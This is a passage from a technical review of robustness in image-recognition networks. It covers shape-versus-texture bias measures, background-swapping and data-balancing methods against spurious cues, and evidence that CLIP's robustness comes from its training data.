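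The modern training recipe raised the accuracy ResNet-50 kept under the 6 × 6 shuffle from 28% to 62%, without changing the network's design. The recipe combined stronger augmentation with a longer schedule and other changes, so how much the augmentation contributed is unknown. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some modern augmentations resemble the shuffle, for example by cutting out square pieces of the image.

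### Can the cue-conflict score be trusted?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found problems with cue-conflict images. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people's agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. If people can't agree on which texture an image contains, a network's failure to classify the image by that texture is weak evidence about the network.

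Models with very different accuracy can also have the same shape bias. A model that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has a shape bias of 80%, and so does a model that gets 80% and 20% right. A training method can therefore raise shape bias just by making a network worse at recognizing textures.

The low numbers in that example are realistic. When ordinary ImageNet-trained networks could answer with any class, they named the shape on 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture on 21%. Restricting the answers to the classes in the test raised these figures to 20% and 30%, but the ratio still excludes about half of the images, on which the networks named neither.

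Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 source photographs from 20 groups of classes. Ten groups are easy to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. They made separate shape and texture images instead of blending the two, and scored a model by how high it ranked the right answer:

sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1/*r*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is the rank of the correct class for image *i* among all the model's classes. A correct first guess earns 1, a second guess 1/2, and a hundredth guess 1/100. Texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of both sensitivities. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, which is almost exactly balanced.

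The new figure is an imperfect correction of the old one. The test uses different classes for shape and texture, so the balance depends on which classes the team picked, and a less recognisable set of textures would have made the same network look shape-biased. The cues also never conflict, so the test measures which cues a network can use, but not which one decides its answer when both are present. The team judged its benchmark partly by whether it gave the results they expected from each training method, so agreement with those expectations is weak evidence.

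Still, the change from 0.77 to 0.49 shows how much the supposed bias depends on the measure. A study that reports only the old score before and after applying a training method can't show that the network got better at using shape.

### Does stylised training shift networks towards shape?

This step of the argument has held up better. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on stylised images alone raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. They used different style-transfer programs for the training and test images, so the network hadn't just learned to ignore the traces of one program. But both programs repaint pictures, so training on repainted pictures still gives the network an advantage on the test.

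The test by Kim and colleagues avoids that problem because it doesn't use style transfer. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three trained using shape-focused augmentation, including stylised images. The three networks had a significantly higher shape preference than the ordinary one on the new test (*p* = 0.018), but the difference on the old test could have been chance (*p* = 0.181). The result is in the expected direction, though three networks provide only weak evidence.

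Besides changing texture, stylising changes a photograph's colours and fine detail, and it alters each image differently. Any of these other effects could make a network more robust, even if its use of shape stayed the same.

### Does using shape make a network robust?

Mummadi and colleagues addressed this question in their 2021 paper, *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* According to Burgert and colleagues, that paper suggests that stylising images may improve robustness independently of shape bias. If so, the lower mCE comes from varied training images, and the shift towards shape is a side effect.

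One of the original results also fits poorly with the causal story. Blurring an image removes its fine texture first and leaves the large outlines, so a network that relies on shape should cope with it especially well. But the network trained only on stylised images did worse than the ordinary one on blurred images, though it did better on almost every other distortion. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of sharp detail and that the network had learned to depend on crisp edges. That is plausible, but it would mean the network relied on a kind of shape that blur destroys. Adding ordinary images to the training set seems to have helped, since the network trained on both sets improved on three of ImageNet-C's four blurs.

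In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) measured the shape bias of 43 models on the old cue-conflict images and their accuracy under five distortions: noise, two kinds of filtering, lower contrast and scrambled phase (a disturbance of the image's wave components). Models with more shape bias tended to be more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.79. This seems to support the claim that shape bias causes robustness, though individual models often break the pattern.

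| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy kept under distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 18% | 67% |
| Inception v3 | 29% | 57% |
| ConvNeXt L | 35% | 78% |
| EVA-02 L | 54% | 80% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 56% | 70% |

CLIP has the highest shape bias of these five but is well behind ConvNeXt, which leans towards texture. The models also differ in size, design and training data. A large model trained on more images may have both more shape bias and more robustness without one causing the other.

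Heinert and colleagues found a better predictor in the ability to use either cue. They smoothed away texture to get a shape version of each image, and filled irregular cells with random pieces of the image to get a texture version. With *Q*ₛ and *Q*ₜ for a model's accuracy on the two versions and *Q*ₒ for its accuracy on the originals, their score is

*R* = (*Q*ₛ + *Q*ₜ) / (2*Q*ₒ)

Its rank correlation with robustness was 0.95. Accuracy on the shape version alone reached 0.89.

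Part of this correlation is built in, because the smoothed and scrambled images are themselves distorted, so the score partly predicts performance on some distortions from performance on others. Even so, the correlation is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks should give up texture for shape. A model that can recognise an animal from either its fur or its outline can still use one when a corruption ruins the other. The detection results on Pascal VOC also fit this reading. Training on stylised images alone brought no gain (70.6 against 70.7), and detection improved only when the network trained on ordinary images as well.

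Whether texture is a bad cue also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues tested networks trained on satellite images, where fields and housing estates are largely defined by repeating patterns. Reducing the texture hurt these networks much more than it hurt networks trained on everyday photographs. Training a network to ignore texture would therefore remove useful evidence for classifying land use.

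### From altered images to unaltered ones

Gains on ImageNet-C show that training on one kind of altered image can make a network more robust to other kinds. Unaltered real images are a harder test, and Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts is a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones.

The clearest success is on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix (which mixes several distorted versions of each training image), and it had high effective robustness on ImageNet-R but none on ImageNetV2. This is probably because heavily distorted photographs have unfamiliar colours and surfaces, as the renditions in ImageNet-R do, whereas distorting the surface of a typical teapot doesn't produce the less typical teapots in ImageNetV2.

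The network used both methods together, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed. It does suggest that the combination helps with images whose surfaces look different from ImageNet's, whether they were digitally altered or painted. This kind of augmentation helps much less when the objects, poses or scenes differ. A more direct way to handle changes in background is to cut objects out and paste them into new scenes.

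### Simple augmentation against specialised methods

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods designed for particular kinds of shift with simple augmentation. The researchers trained more than 100,000 models with 26 methods on eight datasets, none of them ImageNet. In five of the datasets, they could control properties such as an object's colour or a person's hairstyle. They made some properties correlate with the class in the training images, made some values rare and left others out, using these shifts alone or in combination. They then tested the models on images where all values were equally common. The other three datasets have natural shifts: wildlife photographs from new camera locations, satellite images from other regions and years, and tissue slides from other hospitals.

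The table gives average accuracy for a ResNet-18, trained either from scratch or from a network already trained on ImageNet. AutoAugment and RandAugment are general-purpose methods that combine ordinary image alterations. The last three rows are specialised methods. ADA adds adversarial noise to the training images, L2D learns its own alterations of style, and SagNet trains the network to ignore style.

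| Method | Controlled shifts, from scratch | Controlled shifts, pre-trained | Real shifts, from scratch | Real shifts, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| AugMix | 69.0% | 83.2% | 52.0% | 68.1% |
| RandAugment | 71.5% | 85.3% | 51.9% | 68.3% |
| AutoAugment | 69.7% | 85.9% | 52.2% | 70.3% |
| ADA | 63.0% | 80.2% | 52.9% | 69.7% |
| L2D | 66.4% | 82.6% | 52.7% | 68.2% |
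| SagNet | 61.1% | 81.6% | 54.3% | 66.8% |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that simple augmentation does best overall on both synthetic and real data. This seems right for the controlled shifts. RandAugment added 9 points when models were trained from scratch, while the best specialised method for that setting, which isn't in the table, added fewer than 6. SagNet, whose purpose is closest to that of Stylized-ImageNet, added nothing in either column.

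The real datasets support a weaker conclusion. Without pre-training, all three augmentation recipes scored slightly below the network with no special method, although the differences are within the margins of error. With pre-training, the recipes gained 6 to 9 points, but so did ADA and L2D, and the gap between AutoAugment and ADA is too small to be meaningful. ADA and L2D also alter training images, so the comparison is partly between two kinds of augmentation.

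Pre-training on ImageNet mattered more consistently than the choice of augmentation recipe. It added 8 points to the plain network on the real datasets and 16 to 18 points to the three networks with augmentation. This may be because a small network trained from scratch struggles to learn both a difficult task and how to ignore heavy alterations, whereas one that already recognises ordinary photographs only has to learn to ignore the alterations, though the comparison doesn't test this. For someone adapting a network to wildlife or hospital images, the results suggest starting from a pre-trained network and trying a simple augmentation recipe before anything more elaborate.

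## Spurious cues: changing backgrounds and balancing examples

Changing the surface textures in a photograph of a cow leaves the cow in its field, so a network can still use the field to recognize the cow. To break the link between objects and their backgrounds, researchers move objects into new scenes or change how often the training set shows an object in its usual surroundings.

### Is water a spurious cue for a boat?

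Water fits the definition of a spurious cue for boats, because it often appears with them but doesn't make anything a boat, and a boat on a trailer is still a boat. But water is also real evidence. Someone who sees a small white blur on a lake is right to guess that it's a boat, and a model that ignored the lake would probably miss more of the distant boats.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a feature correlated if it often appears with the class but also appears without it, spurious if the classifier has learned to treat it as a sign of the class, and harmful if it is enough on its own to make the classifier predict the class. For example, water does no harm when it makes a model more confident about a boat that is in the picture, but it becomes harmful if the model labels an empty lake as a boat.

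This definition leaves out the opposite failure. A model might correctly report no boat in a picture of an empty lake but still miss a boat in a car park, because it relies on the water as well as the hull. Detecting both failures requires testing on images with the cue but no object and on images with the object but no cue. How much each failure matters depends on whether the model is used, for example, in a harbour camera or to sort second-hand adverts. Boats filmed in a harbour nearly always have water behind them, but boats photographed for adverts often don't.

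### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, tested what happens when an object loses its usual background. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, with 5,045 training images and 450 test images each. They made the altered versions of this set, ImageNet-9, as follows:

1. Take images with exactly one annotated box around an object, and use a program called GrabCut to cut the object out.
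2. Make an empty background by removing everything in the box and filling the hole with copies of the largest strip of the picture outside it. The team avoided neural networks for this step, because a network might have learned to fill a gap in a flower with an insect.
3. Paste the object onto the background of another image, either from the same class (Mixed-Same) or from a random class (Mixed-Rand).

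The measure of interest is the difference between the two:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Comparing with Mixed-Same matters because pasting alone lowers accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the unaltered photographs but 82.3% on Mixed-Same, even though the backgrounds still suited the class. It scored 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, so its background gap was 6.0 points. The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across five ImageNet-trained networks.

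Two of the study's larger figures should be treated with more caution. Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made a network name the background's class, but they searched a large pool of backgrounds for the worst case. They also report that a network needs the background on about 35% of test images, meaning that it classified the whole photograph correctly but not the object on a random background. Pasting must account for some of those errors, since the same network's accuracy fell 12 points on Mixed-Same. On unaltered photographs, the background misled the network only about 3% of the time, so an ordinary test set would hardly reveal the dependence.

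They then trained ResNet-50 on the altered images. Random guessing would score 11%.

| Training images | Unaltered photographs | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 40.5% |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 14.6% |
| Four times as many unaltered photographs | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 43.6% |

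Training on random backgrounds cut the gap from 20 points to about zero, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 13 points. Most of that loss seems to come from training on crude composites rather than from giving up useful context, because training on Mixed-Same, where backgrounds still matched the class, lowered accuracy by 11 points.

In the last row, adding ordinary photographs raised accuracy on random backgrounds more than randomising the backgrounds did, although a gap of 14 points remained. Someone who only wants objects recognised correctly in unusual settings would do better to add photographs, if more are available.

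### Recombining all of ImageNet

Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, apply the same idea to all of ImageNet's training images, with much better cutting and pasting.

1. A program that finds objects from a text description cuts out the object named by the label. The description also includes a broader term, such as "horse" for "sorrel", which helps when the class name is rare. Repeating this with still broader terms gives up to three candidate outlines per image.
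2. An inpainting program fills the hole with plausible scenery.
3. Six ordinary classifiers help pick the best candidate.
4. During training, each object goes onto a random background from any class, at a new size and position and with softened edges.
5. Some of the time the network sees the original photograph instead, and this happens more often as training goes on.

The score in the third step is

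log *F* + log(1 − *B*) + 2 log(1 − |*r* − 0.1|)

where *F* is the average probability the classifiers give the labelled class when they see only the object, *B* is the same for the background alone, and *r* is the object's size relative to the background. A good candidate has a recognisable object and a background that no longer gives it away. The score doesn't check for other classes, though. Cutting the helmet out of a pickelhaube photograph leaves the uniform, and the next object pasted there will share the picture with an unlabelled military uniform.

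The table shows results for two sizes of vision transformer, each trained with moderate and with strong ordinary augmentation, and for ResNet-50. Centre bias is the share of accuracy a network loses when the object moves away from the middle of the image.

| Network and ordinary augmentation | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | Centre bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, moderate | 79.1% → 81.4% | 41.6% → 49.8% | 22.8% → 19.9% |
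| Small transformer, strong | 80.1% → 80.0% | 43.0% → 43.8% | 18.9% → 19.5% |
| Base transformer, moderate | 77.6% → 81.1% | 38.4% → 48.7% | 23.2% → 16.9% |
| Base transformer, strong | 81.9% → 81.9% | 45.6% → 47.7% | 17.7% → 16.8% |
| ResNet-50, moderate | 78.3% → 78.8% | 40.5% → 43.7% | 24.0% → 16.4% |

The gains on ImageNet are large only where ordinary augmentation had not already provided them. With strong augmentation, neither of these transformers improved on ImageNet, although a larger one gained 3.1 points. So part of the benefit probably comes from more varied training images, which other methods also provide. ResNet-50 is better evidence that recombination changes what a network relies on, because its centre bias fell by a third while its ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. However, the centre-bias test uses recombined images, which favours a network trained on them.

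Nauen and colleagues report that the accuracy gap between images with usual and unusual backgrounds narrowed on ImageNet-9 and CounterAnimal, mostly because accuracy on images with unusual backgrounds rose.

Even with better pasting, a small transformer trained only on recombined images reached 68.7% on ImageNet, about 10 points less than with ordinary training. Mixing in original photographs raised it to 81.2%. Those originals contain the link between object and background that the method is meant to break, which may be why the gap narrows but does not close. Preparing the recombined images takes only about twice as much computing as training the base transformer once.

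### When the average hides a failing group

Waterbirds is a small test set that pastes water birds and land birds onto water and land backgrounds, with most birds on the matching one. It has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups *g* of (1/*n*_g) Σ [*p*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ], summed over the images *i* in *g*

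where *n*_g is the number of images in the group, *p*ᵢ the model's answer and *y*ᵢ the label. The next table uses invented numbers for a similar set of 1,000 images and three models. It gives the number of correct answers.

| Group | Images | Uses background only | Uses both | Uses bird only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on water | 480 | 480 | 472 | 432 |
| Land birds on land | 480 | 480 | 472 | 432 |
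| Water birds on land | 20 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Land birds on water | 20 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Average accuracy | | 96.0% | 96.4% | 90.0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 40% | 90% |

A model that uses only the background has an average accuracy of 96%. The bird-only model has the lowest average, but it is the only one that works on every group. It isn't the best choice if birds in actual use appear against the same mix of backgrounds as in the table, because it makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 images, compared with 36 for the model that uses both cues.

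Small groups also make the measure noisy. If a model classifies 8 of 20 images correctly, the usual 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 40% ± 21 points, so a test set needs far more images of the rare combinations than an ordinary sample would contain.

### Balancing, retraining and deleting

The most direct way to help the rare groups is to make all groups count equally in training, so that the background no longer predicts the type of bird. If the training set has the proportions in the table, subsampling keeps 20 images from each group and discards the other 920. Reweighting keeps every image but multiplies the loss on each image from a rare group by 24.

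Subsampling may suit large networks better than reweighting, even though it discards data. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that making networks larger increased worst-group error under reweighting and reduced it under subsampling. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, a large network trained on a subsample got 15.1% of its worst group wrong, compared with 25.6% for a small reweighted network with about the same average error. This is probably because large networks can memorise the few exceptions, and once the loss on them is close to zero, multiplying it by 24 changes little.

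Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared both forms of balancing with more elaborate methods. Balancing did as well, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. Group labels mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them. This choice matters in the invented example, where someone who picks the model with the best average accuracy gets one that fails on 60% of water birds on land.

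Balancing the whole training set may not even be necessary. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argues that an ordinarily trained network learns features of both the object and the background, and just gives the background too much weight. Its method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the network on all the data in the usual way.
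2. Freeze every layer except the last, which turns the features *z* into class scores *Wz* + *b*.
3. Discard *W* and *b*, and fit new ones on a much smaller set in which every group is the same size.

Retraining only the last layer takes little compute, but it works only if the features the new layer needs are still in *z*. This is true often enough for the method to be useful, but not always. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes in their later layers. When they let the new classifier use features from all layers, worst-group accuracy improved significantly on several standard benchmarks.

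A more selective approach deletes only the harmful examples. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) estimates how each training example affects accuracy on the worst group, then removes the most harmful ones. On CelebA, it lowered worst-group error more than balancing did while removing 2.4 times fewer examples, which suggests that many of the images balancing removes are harmless.

None of these methods carries over easily to ImageNet, which has no group labels. Deletion doesn't require them for the training images, but it does require knowing which group the model does badly on. Listing the groups is also impractical, because 1,000 classes and just ten cues that can each be present or absent would produce 1,024,000 groups, almost as many as there are training images.

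### Removing one cue when there are several

Real photographs often have many spurious cues rather than the single one in Waterbirds. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two spurious cues. Each picture shows a city or country car on a city or country background, next to a city or country object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures and neither matches in 0.25%.

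Li and colleagues report that methods for reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut, including style transfer and background augmentation, made it rely more on others on both UrbanCars and ImageNet. They measured the effect of each cue separately because worst-group accuracy covers only the rare pictures in which both cues are misleading.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers a simple explanation. In a linear model, each cue adds its strength to the right answer if it matches the class and subtracts it otherwise:

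margin = strength of the object + strengths of matching cues − strengths of misleading cues

The model is right when the margin is positive. In an invented example, the car has a strength of 2, the background 1.5 and the nearby object 3. Randomising the backgrounds during training reduces the background's strength to zero.

| Test pictures | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 6.5 | 5 |
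| Only the background misleads | 3.5 | 5 |
| Only the nearby object misleads | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both mislead | −2.5 | −1 |

With the remedy, the model misclassifies the third group, which it used to get right. The nearby object has no more influence than before, but the background no longer helps to offset it. The worst margin still improves, and Alavi proves that within this model covering more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy. Testing one cue at a time can therefore make a helpful change look harmful.

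Alavi reports that deep networks, though not linear, showed the predicted pattern on synthetic and real images. In simulations with half the training images edited, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the network still relied partly on the old cue. Mixing original photographs with recombined ones, as ForAug does, may therefore reduce both the side effect and the intended benefit.

### The watermark on the cartons

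Li and colleagues also found an unexpected cue in ImageNet. Many training images of the class "carton" have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the validation images of cartons do. ResNet-50 recognises only 48% of the carton validation images, compared with 76% of all validation images.

ImageNet-W tests the cue by adding a transparent Chinese watermark to every validation image. The table gives the resulting change in percentage points.

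| Model | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on cartons | Average probability of "carton" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −26.7 | +40 | +7.6 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | −17.3 | +52 | +4.9 |
| CLIP, large | −4.4 | +12 | 0.0 |
| Average of all models tested | −10.7 | +26.7 | +1.7 |

The rise in accuracy on cartons is strong evidence that models use the watermark, since writing across a box should make it harder to recognise. It is less clear why accuracy fell on everything else. ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, but the probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, and CLIP lost accuracy without any shift towards "carton". The watermark may hide part of the object, or it may act as a cue for other classes. *Mark My Words* (2023) found that a significant number of other ImageNet classes respond to Chinese watermarks, which supports the second explanation.

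Training on stylised images was associated with a larger gain on watermarked cartons, as expected from the Whac-A-Mole argument, since the method targets texture. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference between 40 and 52 points is six images.

### Searching for cues nobody listed

Neuhaus and colleagues searched for spurious cues in all 1,000 classes. For each class, they applied principal component analysis to the features that contribute to its score, to find the main ways the training images differ. One component for "hummingbird" corresponded to the bird feeder, which is clearly visible in about 15% of the training images. For each component, the team also altered a plain grey image until the component responded strongly. If the resulting image showed a feeder but no bird, and the network classified it as "hummingbird" with high confidence, the feeder was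 probably a harmful cue.

One person spent about 13 hours in total checking ten components per class, and another reviewed the findings. They agreed on 322 harmful cues in 233 classes. The count depends on how strict the criteria are. An earlier search with looser criteria found 630 spurious features in 357 classes.

The team then looked for real photographs that show the cue without the object. Models classified graffiti as a freight car and eucalyptus leaves as a koala. These mistakes don't lower the ImageNet score, because the validation set rarely shows the cue alone. Other cues lower the score, such as jets of water, which appear with both fireboats and fountains. They are more common in the fireboat images, so models mistake fountains for fireboats.

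The Spurious ImageNet test set contains 75 such photographs for each of 100 cues. A model's score is the chance that it gives a class a higher probability on a real example than on a photograph of the cue alone, averaged over the 100 classes. A perfect score is 1 and guessing gives 0.5. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803 when trained only on ImageNet and 0.910 when first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with around 21,000 classes. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the cues, such as bird feeders and flags, so training on it rewards a model for telling them apart from hummingbirds and flagpoles. It also has many more images, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the extra classes contributed.

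These scores are probably too low for some models. Spurious ImageNet includes a photograph only if the cue had misled at least two of four chosen networks, which puts those four at a disadvantage. One of them has the lowest score in the main comparison, 0.630.

Alavi tries to automate the search, starting from a model's mistakes. A program captions the images the model gets wrong and the training images it classifies most confidently, and a language model uses the differences to guess at cues. An image editor then adds or removes each suspected cue, and the method keeps the guesses whose edits change the model's scores more than a placebo edit does. Comparing the two sets of images might have caught the watermark, which appears in many training images of cartons but in none of the validation carton images the model gets wrong. With the whole process automated, training on the edited images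 beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but it did worse than training with exact, hand-specified edits.

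## Coverage: training on broader web data

Editing image backgrounds can break a spurious correlation only after someone has noticed it. Training on a much broader set of images might weaken many spurious correlations at once, including ones nobody has noticed.

Coverage means the kinds of image a training set contains, such as sketches, night scenes or chairs lying on their side. Size means the number of images. The two usually grow together, because anyone who downloads more of the web also gets more kinds of picture. But a few thousand drawings of teapots would add far more coverage than another million photographs of standard teapots. If coverage matters more than size, someone assembling a training set has to find out which kinds of image are missing instead of adding images from any convenient source.

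### CLIP's results in 2021

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. During training, a program takes a batch of images with their captions and computes the similarity *s*ᵢⱼ between each image *i* and each caption *j*. The contrastive loss for image *i* is

−log [exp(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ)]

which is low when the image is much closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch. A second term does the same for each caption. To classify a new image, the program puts every class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a whippet" and picks the sentence closest to the image. This is called zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

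*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's CLIP, tested the model on seven natural distribution shifts. A large version of CLIP was about as accurate as ResNet-50 on ImageNet, although it had not trained on ImageNet's labels. It was far more accurate than models trained on ImageNet when tested on the shifted images, and the gap between its ordinary and shifted accuracy was up to 75% smaller. CLIP's accuracy fell by about 6 points on ImageNetV2, compared with 12 for most models trained on ImageNet.

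A year earlier, Taori and colleagues had found that hardly any method moved a model off the line that predicts accuracy on shifted data from accuracy on ordinary test data. CLIP scored well above that line. But *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found CLIP no more robust than comparable ImageNet models on ImageNet-C, a test set of computer-corrupted images.

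OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so outsiders can't check how many resemble the test images, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out. Researchers who want to know what makes CLIP robust have had to train their own versions on public data.

### Ruling out the other explanations

CLIP differed from earlier models in its training set size (400 million images), the source of those images, its use of captions instead of labels, its contrastive loss, and its use of written prompts to classify images. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022).

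On training set size, they relied partly on Taori and colleagues' finding that training on only a fraction of ImageNet doesn't change effective robustness. This was the least direct part of their case, because those training sets were much smaller than CLIP's.

To test the effect of captions, the researchers needed images with both captions and labels. Many of ImageNet's images came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the training images and called the result ImageNet-Captions. They then trained one network to match these images with their texts, and another of the same kind to predict the images' ImageNet labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both networks showed the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted set, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

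The captioned network classified only 31.5% of ImageNet's images correctly, so it may have learned too little to show the effect of language. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Real captions also led to lower ImageNet accuracy than plain labels. When the team replaced each caption with "a photo of a" and the class name, accuracy rose to 50.5%.

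They also tried to get CLIP's robustness with almost no language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP models trained on this set do become more robust. They first trained a network on the images alone, teaching it to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The two had similar effective robustness.

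They tested over a hundred prompt variations, from 80 sentence templates to random words around the class name. Some variations raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. The invented line used earlier, on which the shift halves the odds of a correct answer, shows how this can happen. A standard model with 75% ordinary accuracy scores 60% on the shifted images. If it answers half of all images at random, its scores fall to about 37.5% and 30%. The line predicts only 23.1% for a model with 37.5% ordinary accuracy, so the model appears to have almost 7 points of effective robustness, even though it has only got worse. The prompts that appeared to raise effective robustness the most had a similar effect.

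Finally, the team tested several networks trained on ImageNet's images without captions, using contrastive and similar methods. These networks had little or no effective robustness, which leaves the choice of images as the main explanation.

The evidence that the training distribution explains the robustness is convincing as far as it goes. The captions experiment holds the images fixed and changes the language, while the YFCC experiment keeps the images and removes most of the language, and both support this explanation. But it is too broad to identify which images to collect, and it is compatible with two very different accounts. A model might learn more general features from varied images, or it might just have trained on images like those in the test. Part of the measured robustness also comes from using ImageNet as the reference for models trained on other data, a problem Shi and colleagues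 later tried to correct.

Captions still matter indirectly, because they make it possible to train on hundreds of millions of images that nobody has labelled. Some of the benefit of broad data disappears if a model later trains on narrow data. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP models became less robust after further training on ImageNet, though they remained more robust than models trained only on ImageNet.

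### Mixing sources and filtering them

Adding a second source of training images can lower a model's effective robustness, even though it makes the training set larger and more varied. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in 2022. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) summarises their finding that a model trained on two sources has an effective robustness between those of models trained on either one. Suppose one source gives a model 10 points of effective robustness on some test and the other gives 2. A model trained on both might have 6, which is 4 points less than with the first source alone.

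This shows that "more web data" is too vague a recommendation, but the second source may still be worth including. Extra images may raise ordinary accuracy, and a user cares about the total number of shifted images the model gets right.

Most research on image recognition keeps the data fixed and changes the model. *DataComp* (2023) set up a contest in which participants change the training data instead. They can filter a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or bring their own data. The organisers supply fixed code that trains a CLIP model on the chosen data, and they test the model on 38 datasets. The contest has several sizes so that groups with little computing power can take part.

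A CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B, the organisers' best filtered set, reached 79.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, 3.7 points more than OpenAI's CLIP with the same network design, training procedure and amount of computing. Only the data differed, so the gain must come from the better selection of images and captions. This result alone is evidence that filtering improves accuracy on ImageNet, but not that it improves robustness.

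Experiments on LAION suggest that many images in a large collection add little to a model's accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed near-copies and very similar pictures from LAION's 400 million images, leaving 200 million. Training a CLIP model on this smaller set lowered its accuracy by less than 1 point on ImageNet, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. They then cut the set to 100 million by removing the images least like any of six ImageNet-based test sets, and a model trained on the remaining images roughly matched the one trained on 200 million.

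The second reduction is a less useful guide for someone building a general model, because it used the test sets to choose which images to keep. Images that look nothing like ImageNet may not improve an ImageNet score but may still be what a user needs.

Filtering can also do more harm than good when data are scarce. When Fang and colleagues kept only the English captions in ImageNet-Captions, 79% of the images remained and ImageNet accuracy fell from 31.5% to 26.5%.

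### Removing the images most like the test

LAION contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised 69% of the sketches with a duplicate in LAION, but only 35% of those with no close counterpart. Perhaps CLIP does well on sketches mainly because it trained on nearly the same ones.

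Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this by removing the suspicious images and training again. Deleting only duplicates would have been too lenient, so they used ImageNet as a yardstick. They measured the similarity *s* of two images by comparing their lists of numbers from a CLIP network. For each test image *t*, they found the closest image in ImageNet's training set, and then deleted every LAION image *x* that was closer still:

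delete *x* if *s*(*t*, *x*) > max *s*(*t*, *z*), taken over all ImageNet training images *z*

Afterwards, the test images were no closer to the reduced LAION than to ImageNet. The team added ImageNet's own training images, with simple captions, so that each test image would have the same closest match in both datasets. The table shows the accuracy of CLIP models trained on the resulting datasets.

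| Images deleted from the training set | Number deleted | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
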